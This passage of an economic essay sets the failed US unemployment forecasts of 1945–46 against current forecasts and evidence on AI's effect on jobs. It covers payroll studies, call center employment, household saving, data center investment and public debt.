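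Henderson (2010), in *The U.S. Postwar Miracle*, claims that only a small percentage of veterans used the allowance. That may be true of any one month, since 900,000 recipients were fewer than one veteran in ten. But veterans moved in and out of unemployment, so the share who drew it at some point must have been larger. Rufus Tucker had forecast about twice as much unemployment as the official figure showed. In his comments on Sapir's paper, he remarked that he had not been far off if veterans in school and in the 52-20 club counted as unemployed. Tucker was defending his own forecast, but his remark suggests that the benefits kept a good many veterans out of the official count.

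### Controls, cheap credit and early planning

The government dismantled its wartime controls in stages. It dropped many controls on production and materials soon after V-J Day, and it allowed some wage increases and let companies pass them on in higher prices. Price control lasted longer. Sapir's figures show that the cost of living was only 3 percent higher in June 1946 than on V-J Day, and wholesale prices were 7 percent higher.

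Truman then vetoed a bill that would have extended price control in a weaker form, and the controls lapsed on June 30, 1946. Henderson reports that food prices rose 12.9 percent in a month and meat prices 29.6 percent. Congress restored the controls in late July with many exemptions. In November, four days after his party lost both houses of Congress, Truman ended all of them except those on rent, sugar and rice.

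The Federal Reserve kept one wartime control in place throughout, holding down interest rates as it had done so that the government could borrow cheaply for the war. Companies could sell bonds at about 3 to 3.5 percent. With prices rising by 8.5 percent a year, a company that borrowed $100 to buy materials owed $103.50 a year later, when the same materials cost $108.50. Companies raised $6.9 billion from stocks and bonds in 1946, more than in any year from 1935 to 1944.

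The government also started preparing early. In 1944 the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, let some companies retool and clear factory space for civilian work. Sapir thought many companies went further than the board's rules allowed. But the economist George Selgin, writing for the Cato Institute, notes that the German offensive of December 1944 ended talk of starting reconversion before Germany's defeat.

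### Two readings of 1946

Higgs, Henderson and Selgin think the economy did well because the government reduced its role in it. Henderson says federal purchases fell 75 percent between 1944 and 1948, with their share of GNP dropping from 44 percent to 8.9 percent, and argues that this freed workers and materials for private use. Higgs gives more weight to "regime certainty", investors' confidence that the government would not threaten their property. He thinks businessmen had distrusted the New Deal officials of the 1930s, and that people friendlier to business replaced many of those officials during the war. He cites a Fortune poll from May 1944 in which 51 percent of executives thought their company's postwar prospects were better than before the war and only 8.5 percent thought them worse. He also points to the rise in stock prices, though the memorandum to Vinson attributes much of the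 stock boom to the expected repeal of the excess-profits tax.

The other reading is that government policy caused much of the private boom. On this view, veterans' benefits and tax cuts kept up household income, cheap credit financed investment, and wartime policy had left people with large savings, partly because the government had sold them war bonds through payroll deductions.

Sapir's work gives the best measure of what policy did. Using his figure for households' extra income, most of which he traced to policy, would have cut the forecast of unemployment in early 1946 by about 3 million, to roughly 5 million. That reduction is more than half of the 5.4 million error. It overstates the effect of deliberate help, because some of the extra income came from higher farm prices, wage increases and larger dividends. It also depends on the forecasters' equations, which had other faults. Even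 so, the size of the reduction makes it hard to conclude that policy did nothing.

The veterans' payments are a problem for the first reading. Henderson's 75 percent leaves out transfer payments (money the government pays people without buying anything from them) because he considers them small relative to GDP, but they weren't small in the first winter. The forecasters had allowed $13.3 billion a year for late 1945, and Sapir found that the actual payments were much higher, which puts them above 7 percent of GNP. Henderson also writes that, of the safeguards Samuelson had hoped for in 1943, the government provided only unemployment pay for veterans. But Samuelson's list also included dismissal pay for soldiers, which the government provided as mustering-out pay.

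The timing of decontrol also counts against the first reading. By April 1946 nonfarm employment had passed its V-J Day level, according to the Truman Library's text of the president's statement, and Truman was still asking Congress to extend price control. The end of price control therefore can't explain the recovery in jobs. The earlier end of production controls could have helped, and so could businessmen's confidence that the remaining controls would end.

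The biggest problem for the second reading is the federal budget. Federal outlays fell from $92.7 billion in fiscal 1945 to $55.2 billion in fiscal 1946, and the deficit fell from 21 percent of GDP to about 7 percent, which was still large and may have cushioned the economy in the first winter. But the government ran a surplus in fiscal 1947 and one of nearly $12 billion in 1948, and unemployment stayed below 4 percent. If the economy had needed deficits to stay near full employment, it should have slumped then. Selgin also disagrees with economists such as Alan Sweezy and Harold Vatter, who credit the larger size of government after the war. He points out that all levels of government together took only a slightly larger share of GDP than before the war.

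Wartime saving is consistent with both readings. Households saved about a quarter of their income during the war because the government kept goods off the market, and they spent more when it stopped. The government could be said to have built up that demand or only to have held it back. The same is true of the shortage of houses and machines that Fujita and colleagues describe. The evidence suggests that the cut in government purchases freed resources for the boom, while transfers and tax cuts helped households pay for it.

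### The full employment bill

The full employment bill, the boldest policy the pessimists wanted, never became law. Senator James Murray introduced it in January 1945. It would have required the president to estimate each year how much the country would produce at full employment and how much the private sector was likely to spend, and the government to fill any gap.

Reducing unemployment from the 8.1 million Hagen forecast in 1945 to the 2.5 million Woytinsky expected at full employment would have taken 5.6 million more jobs. If each extra $1 billion a year in government spending created about 400,000 jobs, the government would have needed to spend about $14 billion more a year. That is more than a third of what all levels of government were buying at the time, and it would have gone into an economy already short of goods.

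The Senate passed the bill by 71 votes to 10 on September 28, 1945. In the House it went to the Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments, whose chairman had asked the Budget Bureau how much unemployment to expect. The bureau's director replied with a staff paper, *Estimate of Unemployment in 1946* (1945), which put the peak at 8 million early in 1946. The paper assumed no change in law or policy, and described its figures as a basis for recommending action, "not actual forecasts".

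The committee received the warning as its makers intended, but it gutted the bill anyway. Opponents told its members that nobody could define full employment and that Keynesian economists couldn't predict private spending with reasonable accuracy. The substitute bill dropped the government's duty to fill the gap in private spending. Truman signed the Employment Act on February 20, 1946. It committed the government to an annual economic report and set up the Council of Economic Advisers and a joint committee of Congress, both only advisory.

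### Did the warnings prevent the slump?

A forecast can fail because people heed it. Suppose engineers warn a city that its river will flood on Friday, and the city builds a wall of sandbags. If the river rises and the wall holds, the streets stay dry because of the warning, but if the river never rises, the engineers were wrong whether or not the city built a wall.

The 1945 forecasts could have prevented the depression they predicted only if officials had responded with measures that Hagen hadn't already counted, and soon enough to matter. The table compares the main measures with his assumptions.

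| Measure | When it took effect | What Hagen had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' benefits | From 1944, more generous later | The benefits then planned |
| Excess-profits tax | Repeal on January 1, 1946 | A cut to 65 percent in 1946, repeal in 1947 |
| Personal income tax | Cut on January 1, 1946 | A smaller cut on the same date |
| Wage and price controls | Looser from August 1945 | No important change |
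| Employment Act | February 20, 1946 | No such law |

The dates count heavily against the idea that the warnings led the government to prevent a depression. The unemployment forecast was already 4.4 million too high in the last quarter of 1945, before the tax cuts took effect and before Congress had finished work on the Employment Act. The government also did the opposite of what an alarmed government would do, releasing soldiers faster than planned and spending $11 billion less in fiscal 1946 than the Budget Bureau had estimated in the autumn.

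The warnings most plausibly changed the outcome through the repeal of the excess-profits tax. The memorandum to Vinson rebuts the claim that repeal would provide jobs and prevent deflation, so people were evidently making that claim, and fear of a slump probably won some votes for repeal. Hagen and Kirkpatrick thought that companies had kept nearly a million workers in late 1945 because of the tax rules. But even if the warnings saved all of those jobs, unemployment without the warnings would have been about 2.9 million, less than half the forecast. Sapir adds that everyone knew before V-J Day that taxes would fall.

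There is a stronger case that the earlier warnings changed the outcome. Fear of mass unemployment after the war may have helped to pass the GI Bill in 1944, and Samuelson had called for benefits of this kind in his 1943 chapter. This might partly excuse Samuelson, but not Hagen or the reconversion office, who made their forecasts a year after the law passed. They were wrong mainly because they misjudged what households and companies would do without prompting.

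### Guarding against the wrong danger

Some critics accused the forecasters of frightening the administration into cutting taxes and loosening controls just as prices were about to rise. Sapir replied that economists had far less direct influence on policy than this implied, and that he and his colleagues had recommended higher taxes and firmer controls than the country got. He thought the real damage was what the economist A. G. Hart had described, that the forecasts made economists less effective in opposing inflationary policies and the hasty end of controls.

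The forecasters expected shortages and rising prices in particular markets but too little demand overall, so they were predicting 8 million unemployed while asking Congress to keep taxes high. A congressman who believed the prediction had good reason to ignore the advice. The memorandum to Vinson was more consistent. It described unemployment as "transitional, not chronic" and inflation as the real danger, so it recommended keeping the excess-profits tax at 60 to 70 percent for another year, but Congress repealed the tax.

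Prices rose 20 percent after the war, and the federal debt that individuals held, much of it war bonds they had bought out of patriotism, lost almost $11 billion in buying power. Bad policy can explain only part of this loss, since price controls had been hiding some of the inflation. A tax cut worth about 3 percent of GNP could explain only some of the rest. Sapir thought that overestimating demand by the same amount would have done far less harm, because it would have strengthened economists' claim to a say in policy.

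## What is being predicted about AI and jobs, and what has happened so far?

The best-known forecast about AI and jobs came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Like the reconversion office's forecast of eight million unemployed, this one has a very large number, a time frame, and a cautious verb ("could") that readers tend to forget. Axios used the words "white-collar bloodbath" in its headline.

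The 1945 forecast failed within months, but Amodei's runs until May 2030. So far unemployment isn't heading toward the level he predicted. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. That doesn't contradict Amodei's forecast, which is about the years to come. Several datasets show employers hiring fewer young people for office work, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

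### The forecasts

The American labor force has about 170 million people, and unemployment was a little over 4 percent when Amodei spoke. A rate of 10 percent would mean about 10 million more people out of work, and 20 percent about 27 million more. Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs might not raise unemployment that much. In the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report about 32 million white-collar jobs. If a third of those are entry-level, losing half of them would put about 5 million people out of work and raise unemployment to about 7 percent, even if none of them found another job. With a definition of white-collar work three times as broad, including nurses, teachers and most managers, the loss would be 16 million jobs and the rate 13 or 14 percent. Unemployment would reach the top of Amodei's range only if something else happened too, such as losses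 well above entry level or a slump caused by laid-off workers spending less.

Amodei has since changed his framing, as Fortune notes. In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", he warned that AI works as a general substitute for human labor. Earlier machines usually replaced one kind of work, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do, but a general substitute could do the new jobs too.

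Others at Anthropic have made similar forecasts. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, reports that two of the company's researchers expected widespread automation of white-collar work within a few years. In September 2026 Anthropic described how the American job market could change under three levels of AI disruption. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, gives the period for that headline figure as four years. On the narrow count of 32 million white-collar jobs, one in five is about 6.4 million, a little under 4 percent of the labor force. That forecast is conditional, like Samuelson's, but the headline leaves out the condition.

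Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey are less gloomy, and think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. In *Workforce in motion*, they also estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations may need to move to new ones, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labor. Eleven million over ten years is 1.1 million a year, while American employers ordinarily lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The comparison makes the predicted disruption look a little milder than it is, because most people who lose a job in an ordinary month can look for the same kind of job elsewhere.

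The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the speed of change depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think many forecasters ignore what stands between an ability and its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. By the same reasoning, a program that reviews contracts won't replace many lawyers until clients, courts and insurers accept its work. Two of the three had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet.

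This position is harder to check than Amodei's, because change that is slower than the technology allows could mean either 5 or 9 percent unemployment in 2030. But it does imply something people can look for: employment should respond to new AI models with long delays, and unevenly across occupations.

The table lists the forecasts that include a number and a period.

| Forecaster | Date | Figure | Period | Condition |
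|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost; unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | One to five years | "Could" |
| Anthropic, as Jassem reports | September 2026 | One in five white-collar jobs lost | Four years | A given level of AI disruption |
| Ramírez and colleagues | September 2026 | 6 to 16 million workers need new occupations, but more jobs created than replaced | Ten years | Pace of adoption and its effect on the demand for labor |

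### From "AI can do the task" to "the worker is unemployed"

Several things have to happen before an AI system leaves somebody unemployed. It has to be able to do some of the person's tasks. The employer has to decide that using it is worth the cost and trouble, and then use the time saved to cut staff rather than produce more. The person who loses the job, or never gets it, has to look for other work and not find any. Forecasters estimate some of these steps and assume the others.

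The most common method is to measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In the best-known ratings, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts fully if a language model could halve the time it takes without making the work worse, and counts as half if the model would also need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count fully and two count as half, scores (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. A score like this covers only the first step, and it doesn't show that AI could do the job without a person. Halving the time a nurse spends on paperwork, for example, leaves the nurse with other work to do.

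Exposure figures are also risky to compare because they measure different things. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) reports that current AI tools could perform work worth 11.7 percent of total American wages, about $1.2 trillion a year. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites a finding by the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor, that a quarter of the world's workers have jobs at least partly exposed to generative AI. This second figure is a share of workers rather than pay, and it includes people with only a few exposed tasks. The agency also thought AI was more likely to change jobs than to replace them. Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, though headlines often present them that way.

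The same estimate of how much work AI could do can lead to very different forecasts of unemployment. Suppose AI could do 12 percent of all paid work. If employers use it for half of that work within five years, turn half of the labor saved into job cuts, and a fifth of the people affected are out of work at any one time, unemployment rises by 0.6 percentage points (0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). If employers use it for 90 percent of that work, turn 90 percent of the labor saved into job cuts, and half of the people affected are out of work, unemployment rises by 4.9 points. The eightfold difference comes from the other three numbers, which nobody has measured well.

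People who extrapolate AI's abilities focus on how fast the 12 percent will grow, and they have good reason to expect it to grow quickly. AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in a standard software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. People who forecast mass unemployment also assume that employers will adopt the technology nearly as fast as it improves and will use it mostly to cut staff. Kapoor and colleagues dispute that assumption. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended tasks, and many jobs consist largely of open-ended tasks. Extrapolating from test scores could therefore overstate how much of a job AI can take over, though it is hard to tell from the scores how long the gap will last.

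Scenario models, like those of Anthropic and McKinsey, start from assumed paths for AI and its adoption and work out what each would do to jobs. This has the advantage of making the assumptions visible. But the width of the range depends on which paths the modelers choose, and Hagen's two projections did not differ for early 1946. McKinsey's highest figure is nearly three times its lowest, so readers can at least see that the estimate is uncertain. The figures count people who would need a new occupation. How many of them would be unemployed, and for how long, depends on how easily they can change occupations.

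Forecasters can also ask employers directly. Greathouse cites a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in fall 2025. This is some evidence of adoption, but it doesn't directly show how many people the employers will hire. Even a survey of hiring plans would have the same weakness as the 1945 survey of manufacturers' investment plans, which many firms later raised. Each employer answers for itself, assuming the rest of the economy stays roughly as it is.

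| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting exposed tasks | Which tasks AI could do or speed up | Nothing about jobs, until somebody adds the later steps |
| Extrapolating AI's abilities | How fast the list of such tasks will grow | Quick adoption, and staff cuts in place of more output |
| Scenario models | Which occupations grow and shrink on a given path | The path itself, and usually how many people find new work |
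| Surveys of employers | What employers want or plan now | That they will do it, whatever other employers do |

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence so far comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that were in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations, used the ratings described above to sort the occupations into five groups by exposure, and compared employment before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

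The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent, while in the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

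That 19 percent is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten of the first group take other jobs instead. The counts are then 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, with nobody out of work. In the actual sample, overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11 percent for those aged 35 to 40. So the young did fall behind, but by much less than 19 percent.

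Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that most of the change came from hiring. Someone who was 23 in November 2022 was 26 or 27 by June 2026 and no longer in the age group, so employers can shrink this group a great deal without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer new graduates. The researchers also used Anthropic's published data on what people ask its model, Claude, to do, and found that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

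The researchers have updated the study several times, and the headline figures aren't directly comparable. The November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put young workers' relative decline at 16 percent after adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. An earlier version put it at 13 percent. The 19 percent figure comes from a simpler measure without that adjustment. On that measure, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

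Compared with the country as a whole, the sample has too many large firms, too much manufacturing and too many people in exposed occupations, and by construction it includes only firms that survived. The gap also looks smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge all this and describe their results as early descriptive indicators that don't establish cause.

### Studies that find little

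Unemployment among recent college graduates didn't spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. One might expect a rise if young graduates couldn't get the jobs they trained for. The paper uses the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August.

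Millions of people left work in 1946 without being counted as unemployed. To check whether the unemployment rate was similarly leaving out graduates, Fairlie and Wu also counted those who weren't looking for work but told interviewers that they wanted a job. This raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the adjusted rate still showed no statistically significant rise in summer 2026.

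Both studies can be right. A graduate who doesn't get a job as a junior programmer may take one in a shop or a hospital, and would then count toward the gap in the payroll data but as employed in the household survey. The survey may also be too small to show a modest effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it isn't precise enough for narrow groups such as young workers in exposed occupations. The survey result, which isn't statistically significant, rules out the large jump in graduate unemployment that several prominent people had predicted for that summer, but not a small one.

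In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo also find no effect on employment, but they do find one on pay. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude to identify the highly exposed ones. After 2023, real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent compared with the rest. Edlich and Slok estimate that this costs 5.8 million workers a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

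This conflicts with the payroll study, which found that employers adjusted by hiring fewer people and hardly changed base pay. Edlich and Slok combine workers of all ages, and for that whole group both studies find that employment in exposed occupations has held up. The payroll study is probably more reliable on pay. Edlich and Slok find the largest effects among the lowest earners, including a 24.3 percent decline for service workers, and no significant effect for the highest paid. That is odd for a technology that people use mainly in offices. Pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast as the economy reopened after the pandemic. When that ended, wage growth would have slowed in many low-paid occupations whether or not workers used AI.

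### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit for retraining workers, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers projected white-collar employment in 2026 from its growth between 2005 and 2019, and got about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. The researchers think the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off.

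White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, presumably because employers didn't replace everyone who quit or retired. The rest of the shortfall, about 800,000, is jobs that would have been added since then if the old trend had continued.

Like the 8.1 million of 1945, the 1.5 million is a residual estimate, although here the researchers subtract an actual count from a projection. An error of 1 percent in the projection is 334,000 jobs, more than a fifth of the shortfall. If the growth rate behind the projection is too high by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the projection is about 230,000 jobs too high after seven years, which is 15 percent of the shortfall. The whole shortfall would disappear if the underlying growth rate of white-collar jobs had been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower since 2019 than before. That would be a big change, but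 the years since 2019 have been unusual.

There are reasons to think job growth would have slowed even without AI. *U.S. economy is losing workers due to immigration restrictions, retirements*, a December 2026 article in the Indianapolis Business Journal, describes one of them. A country with fewer workers will have fewer jobs than an old trend implies. But a shortage of workers should hold back every kind of employment, and the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar work shrank. So the shortage can explain part of the 1.5 million missing jobs, but it does little to explain why they are office jobs.

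The report also found that, in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share hardly changed across the whole economy. This fits the payroll study, but postings are weaker evidence than payrolls because AI has made it easier to advertise a job without much intention of filling it.

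RAISE US has a stake in the subject. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak 2026), former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded it to help workers adapt to AI. It started with more than $500 million, and its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Raimondo warned Boak of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". Some of the forecasters of 1945 also wanted to spur the government to act, and in both cases the motive doesn't make the figure wrong. The researchers were more careful than the reconversion office had been, and warned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

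Suppose they don't, AI caused the whole shortfall, and each missing job left one person unemployed. That would add about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate. To reach even the bottom of Amodei's range, the effect would have to become more than six times as large by May 2030. Growth that fast isn't impossible, given how quickly AI's abilities have improved, but in the data so far the gap has widened by a few points a year.

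### Call centers

Call centers are a useful test of AI's effect on jobs, because answering customers' questions is one of the tasks AI chatbots do best and many of the jobs are alike. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* gives 70 quarterly figures since 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

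Others describe a boom in outsourcing. Outsourcing companies in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and the industry is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Slok, the Apollo economist, claims more broadly that AI is fueling the expansion of overseas call centers, Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

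The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Revelio Labs covers call centers everywhere, and the decline began in rich countries. The Philippine figure covers one country and includes other kinds of office work. The Philippines gains jobs when an American company closes a call center in Ohio and opens one in Manila, so its employment can grow while the worldwide total falls. Slok's claim is harder to reconcile with Revelio's figures if he means overseas call centers as a whole.

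The decline is also slow, at less than 2 percent a year. Enough call center workers quit each year that a company can shrink that fast without dismissing anyone. Three years after the peak, most of the jobs are still there, even though call centers had seemed an obvious place for chatbots to replace workers first. The evidence that AI caused the decline is mainly that the two happened at about the same time.

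### Interest rates, overhiring and the other suspects

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the fastest rise in American interest rates in decades and at the end of a hiring boom in technology. This timing is the main difficulty in interpreting the data. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, but companies that had borrowed cheaply and hired too many of them in 2021 would have stopped hiring in 2023 even without chatbots.

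Timing helps to separate these explanations. If interest rates were the cause, the gap for young workers should have stopped growing some time after rates peaked, but it was still widening in mid-2026. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. If the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom were the cause, the decline should have ended once employment in exposed occupations returned to its pre-boom level relative to other occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it had already returned to that level by November 2022 and then kept falling. Overhiring therefore explains the first few months of the decline better than the last two years.

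However, some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap therefore depends on which year a forecaster chooses as the dividing line, the same problem as with the Burning Glass trend.

The effect of education is harder to separate from the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that require similar levels of education. Perhaps the market for graduates is weak in general, for example because there are too many of them, and this looks like an effect of AI because graduates do exposed work. Or perhaps AI does the work that people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect of AI. Statistical adjustment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that graduate jobs suffer. It would help to compare graduates whose work is mostly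 written down, such as junior accountants, with graduates whose work isn't, such as physiotherapists. The payroll study finds that declines are concentrated where the knowledge is codified.

Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 rose more in occupations that people can do from home. If someone can do a job from home in Denver, someone else can do it from Bangalore, and AI can usually help with it too, so offshoring could also explain some of the rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after allowing for remote work and outsourcing, so the two studies differ somewhat on this point.

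By the summer of 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, and that holds for any reasonable choice of trend or comparison. Young people in occupations exposed to AI were doing worse than other young people, and the gap had been growing for so long that interest rates alone are a poor explanation. It is still unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and whether the young people who weren't hired found comparable work.

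Several economists have tried a more direct test, comparing companies that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. But as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, companies don't adopt AI at random. A fast-growing firm may buy AI tools because it can't hire quickly enough, which makes AI appear to create jobs, while a firm in trouble may buy them to cut costs. Companies can also stop hiring in anticipation of AI, and these would still count as companies without it. And if a company with AI takes customers from a rival without it, the rival loses jobs, so AI would appear to protect jobs in the comparison when it had destroyed them.

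## Would spending make up for jobs lost to AI, as it did in 1946?

New spending would probably replace some of the jobs that AI took. But each dollar would create fewer jobs than in 1946, and most of the conditions that made Americans spend so freely then are missing today. The shocks also differ, because when the government stopped buying in 1945, it left workers, factories and materials idle in a country short of goods that only people could make. Job vacancies fell when the war ended but stayed above their prewar level, Fujita and colleagues report. Every later fall of that size came with a similarly large rise in joblessness.

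AI lets firms make more with less labor for each unit of output, and nobody has stopped buying. The number of jobs equals total output divided by output per worker. Output per worker fell in 1946, which kept more people in work. If AI raised output per worker by 10 percent, about 91 people could do the work of 100, and customers would have to buy 10 percent more to keep all 100 in work.

The number of jobs that spending creates also depends on what people buy. Suppose households spend another $100 billion, $60 billion of it pays for labor, and each job costs an employer $100,000 a year. That spending would create 600,000 jobs. If AI did three-quarters of the work, the same spending would create 150,000, and more of the money would go to whoever owns the AI. Unmet demand directly made up for the war jobs lost in 1945, but it would make up for jobs lost to AI only if people wanted things that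 need human work.

### Which conditions of 1946 still hold?

| Condition | 1945–46 | 2026 | Status today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households can save much less | Saving was far above normal | Saving is already low | Absent |
| Households have money in reserve | Large holdings of bonds and deposits | Large stock gains for the rich, record debt overall | Present mainly for the rich |
| People are overdue for houses and goods | Factories had made few cars for years | Cars are in the shops, but many cities lack houses | Absent, except for houses |
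| Firms want to invest | Investment started from almost nothing | An AI building boom is under way | Present |
| The government can afford tax cuts | War spending was ending | The deficit is large without a war | Reversed |
| Borrowing costs less than inflation | Yes, by a wide margin | No | Reversed |
| More output needs more workers | Output per worker was falling | AI raises output per worker | Reversed |

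In 1946 the fall in the saving rate from 27 to 12 percent let households spend about a fifth more from the same income. In October 2026 households saved 4.1 percent of their after-tax income, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). If they stopped saving, their spending would rise by only about 4 percent. They have already been saving less, and Marketplace's *GDP is up 3.4%, but the savings rate is down* (2026) attributes part of that summer's growth to the decline in saving. People who feared that AI would take their jobs would probably start saving more.

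Households could borrow instead, though they already owe a lot. The total reported in *Americans are carrying a record $19.1 trillion in household debt* (Broderick, 2026) is about 78 percent of a year's disposable income. A record in dollars isn't alarming in itself, because prices and incomes rise too. About 5 percent of the debt was in some kind of trouble in the third quarter of 2026, similar to the level before the pandemic and far below that of the financial crisis, according to *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026). Most households could therefore borrow more, but lenders are least willing to lend to people who have just lost their pay. *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026) reports a growing divide between rich and poor neighborhoods.

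A small group held most of the savings in 1946, and the top fifth of earners now do about half or more of all consumer spending. Economists told Marketplace that much of the wealth these households can fall back on comes from AI-driven stock gains. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks that rising share prices have so far supported spending more than companies' investment in AI has, but that they are also more fragile. Families with AI shares would lose money if AI disappointed investors, whereas a family in 1945 could cash in a war bond whatever happened to the aircraft industry. If AI replaced many workers, the shares might hold their value, but most of those workers would own few of them.

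Americans aren't overdue for cars and washing machines as they were in 1946, because factories have kept making them. Services now account for most of the growth in spending, including $52.1 billion of the $63.8 billion rise in October 2026. Demand for services doesn't build up the way demand for cars does, because someone who has missed six haircuts needs only one. Demand has built up mainly for housing, which takes a lot of human labor to build. But the end of the war eased the 1945 housing shortage by freeing builders and materials. Today's shortage has more to do with land-use rules and building costs, and office layoffs would do little to change either.

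### Data centers and the jobs they create

Business investment is the condition that looks most like 1946. Between early 1945 and the spring of 1946, private spending on buildings, equipment and inventories rose from 3 to 13 percent of GNP. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year, or 2.3 percent of American GDP. Even if all of that spending were new and went to American firms, it would be less than a quarter of the earlier rise as a share of output.

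*The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that this spending has made AI a net creator of jobs for now, especially in the skilled trades. It gives no count, but the United States produces about $200,000 of GDP per worker. If half of the $740 billion pays for foreign chips and projects abroad, the other $370 billion supports roughly 1.9 million jobs, a little over 1 percent of the labor force. The true number could easily be half or twice that.

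Those jobs last only as long as companies keep building, because a finished data center needs few staff. Bivens thinks AI spending is fragile and could fall sharply over the following year. A firm that built a car plant in 1946 then had to hire people to run it, whereas some of the machines in a data center will do work that people are now paid to do.

### Public debt and room for tax cuts

Federal debt is about as large relative to the economy as it was after the war. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts it at 100 percent of GDP, a level it had exceeded only in 1945 and 1946. But the debt is now growing, and the Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects that it will reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036, above the 1946 peak of 106 percent.

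In 1946 Congress could cut taxes by about 3 percent of GNP and still shrink the deficit, because war spending was ending. No such saving is available now. The deficit in fiscal 2026 was about 6.2 percent of GDP, and a tax cut of the same relative size would push it above 9 percent. Net interest on the debt rose 11 percent in a year (Revell, 2026, *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge*). At 3.4 percent of GDP, it is the highest on record.

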